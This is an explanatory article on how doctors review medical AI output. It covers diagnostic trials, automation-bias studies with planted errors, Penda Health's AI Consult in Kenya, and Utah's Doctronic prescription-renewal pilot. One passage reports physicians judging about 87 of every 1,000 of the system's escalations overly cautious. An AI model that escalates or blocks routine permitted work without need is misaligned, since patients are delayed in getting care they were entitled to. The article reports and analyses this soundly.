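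### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

The best-known trial took place in late 2023 and is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 50 American doctors into two groups. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, and one group could also use ChatGPT, running GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the final diagnosis and the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each possibility and the choice of further tests.

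Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran GPT-4 on the cases three times without a doctor, and its median score was 92%.

The doctors gained almost nothing from using a tool that outscored them. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may partly explain this. The researchers had refined their own prompt in advance, whereas nine of the 25 doctors in the ChatGPT group had used ChatGPT at most once before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists other possible reasons, such as doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The review notes that the trial tested none of them.

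The 92% is also a poor guide to how GPT-4 would have done in a clinic, because doctors had already questioned and examined the patients, picked out the relevant findings and written them up. Goh and colleagues warn against treating the result as support for using language models to diagnose patients without a doctor.

Later trials found better results for doctors working with models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the same group asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. They also took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a trial in which 58 doctors in Pakistan averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which appears to be a preprint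 of the same trial, reports that the participants had training in language models. That training may account for some of the gain, but these doctors also had much more room to improve than the Americans, who scored 74% without a model on a different set of cases.

Everett and colleagues suspected that an ordinary chatbot was the wrong tool, so for *From Tool to Teammate* they built a version of GPT-4 designed to work through a case with a doctor. It helped both when doctors consulted it first and when they used it for a second opinion. However, according to *AI Consilium*, doctors with the custom tool did not clearly outperform the model alone.

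### Advice with planted errors

Average scores don't show how often doctors catch a model's mistakes, because a good model makes few, so researchers add some deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

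Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of the errors because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the doctors who received planted errors were right in only about 62% of the flawed cases, since their overall average of 76.1% is halfway between 90.5% and 61.7%. The adjusted gap of 18.3 points implies about 54%. On these estimates, doctors missed roughly four in ten planted errors.

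The rate was probably lower among doctors who read the bad advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct answers came from doctors who never saw the error.

But automation bias may not explain the whole drop. The comparison group had correct advice on the same three cases, and some of its doctors would have got those cases wrong without it. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. It would also have shown whether doctors do better with advice that is wrong half the time than with none. The trial does establish that 20 hours of training does not make doctors reliable reviewers.

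Experiments with older and more specialised kinds of AI have produced very different rates:

- *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.
- McKnight's Senior Living reports a study in which clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly unaided and 11.3 points fewer when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding explanations to those predictions recovered only 2.3 points, which could be chance.
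- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, put automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but may have made the resulting errors worse.
- In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in 12.

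The lung pathology result is some evidence against the worry that people stop checking a model that is nearly always right. This model was wrong only 2.3% of the time, and pathologists followed its error in just a tenth of those readings, though they may have been wrong for other reasons in some of the rest. Being able to examine the slide themselves doesn't seem enough to explain this, since the mammogram readers also had an image and did far worse. The rates vary so much that a hospital can't assume its doctors will catch errors at the rate found in another study.

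Warnings about particular answers help somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with a similar design, in which 72 doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a coloured light showing how accurate three other language models judged the recommendation to be. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The method may work less well outside a trial, because a model can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one it would have made itself, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

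### Committing to an answer first

A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the model's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one unaided, they saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a retrieval tool running on the open model Llama-4 Scout. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

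Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

That figure is higher than the catch rate because it leaves out the questions that doctor and model both got wrong. In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctor had started with the right answer in 48 of those and kept it in 31. Committing first can only protect an answer that is already right, and in the other 44 decisions the doctor had started with a wrong one. None of those 44 ended with the right answer. The catch rate was therefore 31 out of 92, or about 34%.

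Doctors were much more likely to give up a right answer when CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but the gap is very large. CORA was right more often when doctors found its citations convincing, but grounding also makes some wrong answers easier to trust. The lawyers who relied on real but inapplicable cases faced a similar problem.

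Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answer immediately, so their study can't show whether committing first made doctors harder to mislead. Other evidence on timing is mixed. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which used published endocrinology cases, found that doctors rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but were more easily misled when the output came early and with little help in interpreting it. Everett and colleagues found that their tool helped whether the doctor or the tool went first. A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

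In 2025, Google researchers tested a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, their experimental medical chatbot, that interviewed patients but could not give them individual medical advice. It then drafted a diagnosis and a plan for a doctor to edit and approve before anything reached the patient. In 60 simulated consultations, its drafts were better than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restriction, and reviewing its drafts also led to better final decisions.

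This arrangement saves the doctor time, unlike having the doctor commit to a diagnosis first. But the doctor learns about the case from the model's summary, with a diagnosis already attached. If AMIE's interview didn't cover a symptom, the doctor may have no reason to suspect that it matters. A hospital could have doctors record their own diagnosis from the interview transcript before they open the draft, at least for a sample of patients. This would save less time, but the hospital would learn how often its doctors disagree with the model when they haven't yet seen its answer.

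### A model that checks clinicians

At Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and a model checks for mistakes. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship and treats everything from coughs to chest pain.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which is part of the clinics' electronic record system. When a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of what deserves an alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open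 or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave their decision unchanged.

Penda had to experiment with the timing of the check. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The final version checks each decision after the clinician has made it but before anyone acts on it.

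In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. At that rate, AI Consult prevented roughly one treatment error in every 14 visits, but about half of visits still had a treatment error. These shares are rough because pairs of doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained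 an error.

A clinician who took the model's green tick as approval would often have been mistaken. Among visits where the model's last signal on treatment was green, the raters found a treatment error in about a third. For diagnosis, the figure was about a fifth.

The alerts also did little until Penda's managers pushed clinicians to act on them. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as those who couldn't see them, and any reduction in diagnostic or treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how their record on red alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

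Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, down from 45% of visits to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. The decline could also partly reflect better note-taking, since the tool encouraged longer notes and both the model and the raters judged only what was in the record.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. Patients' answers may also be a poor measure of care, because those who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who got only appropriate ones. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. OpenAI funded the study, employed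 several of its authors and took part in the analysis.

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool, but the result was also compatible with no effect. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

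The trial did confirm that the tool improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, but the benefit may have been lost when clinicians didn't follow its advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. About 4% were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel considered 72% of their responses unjustified. These clinicians rejected too much good advice, unlike the doctors in the planted-error trial, who accepted too much bad advice. The second trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool because the researchers wanted to see what would happen in routine care.

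An average over 14 days can also miss rare but important catches. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, credits the tool with helping her spot a possible heart defect in an infant. "That child would have just gone home," she says. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, though a trial of a few thousand patients can't rule it out.

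Having the model check the clinician has a clear safety advantage, because if the model overlooks a mistake, the patient usually gets the care they would have had anyway. When a doctor checks the model instead, the patient suffers any error that the model introduces and the doctor overlooks. Penda's arrangement can still do harm, through bad alerts that clinicians follow or green ticks that reassure them too much, but neither study found a case in which the tool's advice had injured a patient.

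### Whether a reviewer can make a good model worse

Keeping clinicians in charge, as Penda did, is easy to defend while they have information about the patient that the model lacks, but harder when the model is better at the task than the person reviewing its output.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

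The effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, but performed worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. The type of task also mattered. Combining them reduced performance on decisions, where people chose among fixed options, but seemed to improve it when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and the gain could be due to chance.

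The table compares two of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, on hotel reviews and birds, with two of the medical studies. The last figure for CORA comes from the counts above.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnosing written cases (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
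| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 83% | 88% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In the dermatology study, the doctors corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers but ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, which left them less accurate than CORA alone. As models improve, the losses will tend to outweigh the corrections, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. If a model is right 98% of the time and a reviewer corrects 34% of its errors, the reviewer does more harm than good by changing more than about 7 in every 1,000 right answers to wrong ones.

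Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors, having a doctor correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They attribute this to people's well-documented distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and to the loss of skill that comes from relying on a machine. They expect AI to be ready to work without a doctor in some clinical workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a health company in which Vinod Khosla has invested, and Vinod Khosla also has a stake in OpenAI.

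The meta-analysis is weaker support than it looks. Its search ended in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, so few of the systems can have been language models. It also provides little evidence about reviewers with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found only 10 in which participants were told whether they were right. Results tended to be better in those studies, especially when the AI also explained its answers. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative, because no study varied the feedback itself. Practising doctors often get little feedback, since patients who recover or go elsewhere may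 never come back. An employer could supply some by planting errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

A more basic reply is that accuracy is the wrong measure when some errors are more serious than others. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves note that a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare, very serious mistakes. If the 31 answers that doctors corrected had included a missed melanoma, and the 67 they made wrong had been confusions between mild rashes with the same treatment, the review would have been worthwhile. This argument holds only if reviewers catch the dangerous errors, which none of these experiments measured. The JAMA essay does concede that doctors still match or beat AI on some cases with unusual features, and that models can behave unpredictably when testers deliberately try to make them fail.

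Most of the essay's evidence also comes from simulations, as its authors acknowledge. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while doctors given a subset of those cases did so in 16%. In another, Microsoft's diagnostic system beat doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. One exception is a 2023 randomised trial in which real patients with diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care, but adjusting one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosis. Penda's experience suggests caution about the simulated results, because the tool used there clearly improved what clinicians wrote down but had no clear effect on patient outcomes.

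Accountability is another reason given for keeping doctors involved. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support doctors rather than replace them, and a patient who is harmed needs someone who must answer for it. But a hospital can accept liability for a model's diagnoses without having a doctor approve each one. If it keeps a doctor who can't catch the errors, it mainly gains someone to blame. Green warned of the same problem with oversight rules in government.

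Under escalation, a clinician reviews only some of a model's cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *READY or Not*. They gave 16 AI systems 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

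A target of 76% is far too low for treating patients, and escalation can't catch mistakes the model makes confidently. But escalation leaves most of the model's correct answers alone, and the dermatologists did harm by overriding correct answers. Utah has taken a different approach by choosing one narrow task, prescription renewals, and withdrawing doctors' review of it in stages.

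## Prescription renewals in Utah: review withdrawn in stages

In January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for patients in Utah. At first, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, physicians are to review renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually to review only a sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewals.

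American law does not normally allow this. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) can temporarily suspend state rules so a company can test a product, and it did so for Doctronic. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The argument for the pilot is that people who can't get a renewal in time stop taking their medicine. The AI office cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Only some of those patients missed doses because a prescription ran out, and nobody yet knows how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

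### A renewal from start to finish

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the contract that the state and Doctronic signed in October 2025, sets out the procedure. A patient opens a free account and acknowledges a notice that they are dealing with AI and can complain to the state. An outside service verifies their identity. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If the software can't do this, the process stops and the patient gets an email address for technical support.

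Next, the system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that supplies records of filled prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI interviews the patient. It confirms how and why they take the drug, and asks whether it is working and whether they have side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, anything else they take, changes in their health, and whether they have had the blood tests they need.

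If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal and sends it to the patient's pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. A pharmacist with doubts can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point. Each renewal costs $4, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

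The system has to escalate a case that falls outside the guidelines, looks too complex or contains conflicting information. Medical Economics (2026) lists worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions among the triggers.

The system may renew only the 192 drugs on a list attached to the contract (press reports usually say 191). The list includes vitamin E, blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The state says the pilot is for chronic conditions, though benzonatate, a cough medicine, is also on the list. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

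These limits remove much of the risk, because a clinician has already judged the drug suitable and the patient has usually been taking it. The remaining risk is that something has changed since then. A renewal can harm the person who asked for it, unlike an insurance payment, which Anthropic's policy lets a model approve without prior review.

### The three phases

| Phase | Cases covered | What physicians review |
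|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Two press accounts differ from the contract. The contract counts the first 250 patients, whatever drug they take, while MedBound Times reports that physicians will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The contract also requires review of every decision in phase two, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes as a check on 10% of cases.

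Whether prior review is counted by patient or by drug class makes a large difference. The contract's list sorts the drugs into nine classes, so counting by class would mean 2,250 renewals with prior review, while counting by patient gives an average of 1.3 patients for each drug on the list. Some patients will renew several drugs, but common ones such as blood pressure pills will probably account for most requests, and physicians may never see the system handle many of the others before prior review ends.

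The contract also lists the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it does not set a score that the system must reach. The state has since said that the system must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins. The AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so it can stop the pilot without a required score. But without one, nobody outside the office can predict what result would lead it to stop the pilot.

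Phase two still offers patients some protection. If a physician finds a mistake the next day, someone can phone the patient, who will have taken only one or two pills. That works only if the review is quick, but the contract sets no deadline for it.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the AI office published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for instance because the patient needed new lab work. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information before deciding on the other 9%.

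A higher figure, 97%, is the share of recommendations that at least one of two physicians approved. Fierce Healthcare explains that a second physician reviewed the requests for more information in that 9% and thought most of them unnecessary.

The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests. The real number was probably much smaller, since Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
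|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | about 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | about 22 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% is the more useful of the two figures. The second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If a second physician had reread the approvals too and queried, say, 5% of them, the two would have agreed on only about 86% of the recommendations.

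Neither figure measures how often the AI was right. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they and the AI could both approve a renewal that a missing test result would have ruled out. They were also Doctronic's own physicians, and trials of doctors reviewing models' advice suggest that many accept wrong advice even when they have no stake in the product. The AI office has started an independent review, which should provide better evidence.

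About three months in, the state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic graded the cases in which its system and its physicians disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the AI office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

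### How much a clean record proves

Even if physicians find no serious error in the first 250 patients, the true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n patients in a row have no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rate is therefore below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

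This assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, roughly the share of planted errors that doctors caught in one trial, the limit rises to 3/(0.6 × n).

| Patients with no serious error found | Upper limit if reviewers notice every error | Upper limit if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of phase one) | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,250 (end of phase two) | 0.24% | 0.40% |
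| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

A clean phase one would rule out a system that seriously harms one patient in 50, which is useful but a low standard for a service meant for the general public. Even both phases together could miss a system that makes a serious error with one patient in 1,000. It would have a 29% chance of getting through all 1,250 cases without one, and would then make about 100 such errors per 100,000 patients. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases, 24 times as many as the first two phases provide.

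The limits are much weaker for any particular drug. If ten of the 1,250 patients take the blood thinner apixaban and all ten renewals are sound, the error rate for apixaban could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it is accurate only for larger samples.) An overall error rate based mostly on renewals of blood pressure pills and antihistamines is weak evidence about the drugs most likely to injure someone.

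Phase three adds evidence but very little protection. If the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error in one out of 5,000, it would make two serious errors a month. Physicians reviewing 5% of renewals would see one of those errors about every ten months, and the other 19 or so would reach patients unreviewed. But the physicians would also review 6,000 renewals a year, and if they found no serious errors in that time, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.05%. The state can therefore learn more about the system's error rate from sampling than from the first two phases together, but only after the fact.

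None of this proves that the AI would be more dangerous than ordinary care, since physicians make mistakes with renewals too. But without a comparison group, Utah can't tell whether an error rate of 0.24% would be better or worse. It could create one by randomly assigning some requests to clinicians working without the AI. It could also withdraw prior review one class of drugs at a time, as each class built up enough cases. MedBound Times described roughly this staged plan, which would have been better than the current one.

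### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without this judgement could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

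The heads of the AI office and the state's licensing division refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Their main reason was that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory, but they invited the board to look at the pilot's data as they came in. They also complained that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at its next public meeting, on 21 May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

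The refusal is a good answer for phase one but a poor one for phases two and three, because the pilot is supposed to withdraw the physician review that made it safe in April. Other groups have focused on this withdrawal. In June the American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, pointing out that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) also disputes that renewals are an administrative task that is safe to automate.

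Doctronic replies that much of this reassessment doesn't happen now. Its proposal to the state claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If so, the AI's interview is more thorough than what many patients currently get. The AI office believes that covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue with limited individual review, but concedes that national data on this are thin. The board compares the AI with a careful physician rather than with the hurried review Doctronic describes.

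Relations have since improved, although at a special meeting on 18 June, according to the Utah Medical Board, one member complained that the state had started by asking how to do this rather than whether it should. Those at the meeting also discussed a working group with the AI office. The office's director, Zach Boyd, has since told Fierce Healthcare that the group is in place.

### Whether the system needs the full medical record

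The critics' most specific complaint is about grounding. Doctronic's system relies on a photograph, a record of filled prescriptions and the patient's own answers, and does not require the patient's medical record.

In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges what this leaves out. A medical record may contain recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, allergic reactions and new diagnoses that the patient doesn't mention. It may also include a hospital letter stopping a drug whose prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data.

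Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes, and a hospital blood test last month showed that their kidneys were failing, which can make the drug dangerous. The patient didn't understand the result and doesn't mention it. The bottle, the Surescripts record and the interview all match, so the AI has no conflict to escalate and recommends renewal. A physician reviewing the same information will probably approve it too. Physician review can't make up for missing information of this kind, and the case would count as a success in the published results. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said in May that the AI can be only as good as the information it gets, and that patients leave things out, sometimes by accident.

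The AI office argues that other parts of American medicine manage with no more information than this. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. But the office largely undercuts this comparison by accepting that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may know them, and that past records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot is for.

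The memo describes three options. Under the strictest, Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's record or holding a free video appointment. The office rejected this because it would shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help. It cites one estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some of them would have no record to retrieve. The office also decided against leaving things as they were, and instead required Doctronic to recommend retrieving the record or booking the appointment by the patient's second visit. Patients can decline both and still get their renewal, but Doctronic must document why.

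The office considers this safe enough partly because a physician reviews every renewal in phase one, which again will not be true later. Its other reason is that the list of drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin, several statins and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. The memo itself gives kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests as examples of what a full record offers.

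The memo's last pages contain a better idea, which is to decide drug by drug how much information the system needs. The office proposed these changes after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular medicines:

- Doctronic would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.
- Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. They would also need current lab results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that.
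- The system could not renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone, and long-term users would need a visit at 60 days and then every quarter.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at 90 days.

If a rule like this covered metformin, it would stop the renewal in the example, but it would not require a medical record from someone renewing an antihistamine. It would also improve safety more than asking every patient once for access to their medical records and letting them refuse.

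### Responsibility for a wrong renewal

The contract leaves patients free to sue Doctronic. But the AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the May memo, the office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

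The state has also promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI decided, if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. So in the later phases, a prescription could carry the name of a physician who has never looked at it. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary, Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.

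### Changes to the system, and the pilot in autumn 2026

Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a product after approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's co-founders already have changes in mind. Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates unnecessarily. Matt Pavelle hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss drugs, including injectables, which the company left off the first list for safety.

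Either change would weaken the evidence from the earlier phases. If the company loosens the escalation rules, the system will approve some of the 87 requests per 1,000 that physicians thought it escalated unnecessarily, but probably also some of the 193 that it was right to escalate. The first 250 patients would then have tested a more cautious system than the one in use. Under a strict reading of the 3/n rule, the count would start again after every significant change, including a change of the underlying model. The contract does not require this, although the AI office must approve amendments to Doctronic's plan in writing.

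Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch. Since that phase covers only 250 patients, either few people had used the service or the state was in no rush to start the next phase. The contract's 12-month term ended in late October 2026 unless the AI office granted the one extension the contract allows, and it is unclear whether the office did.

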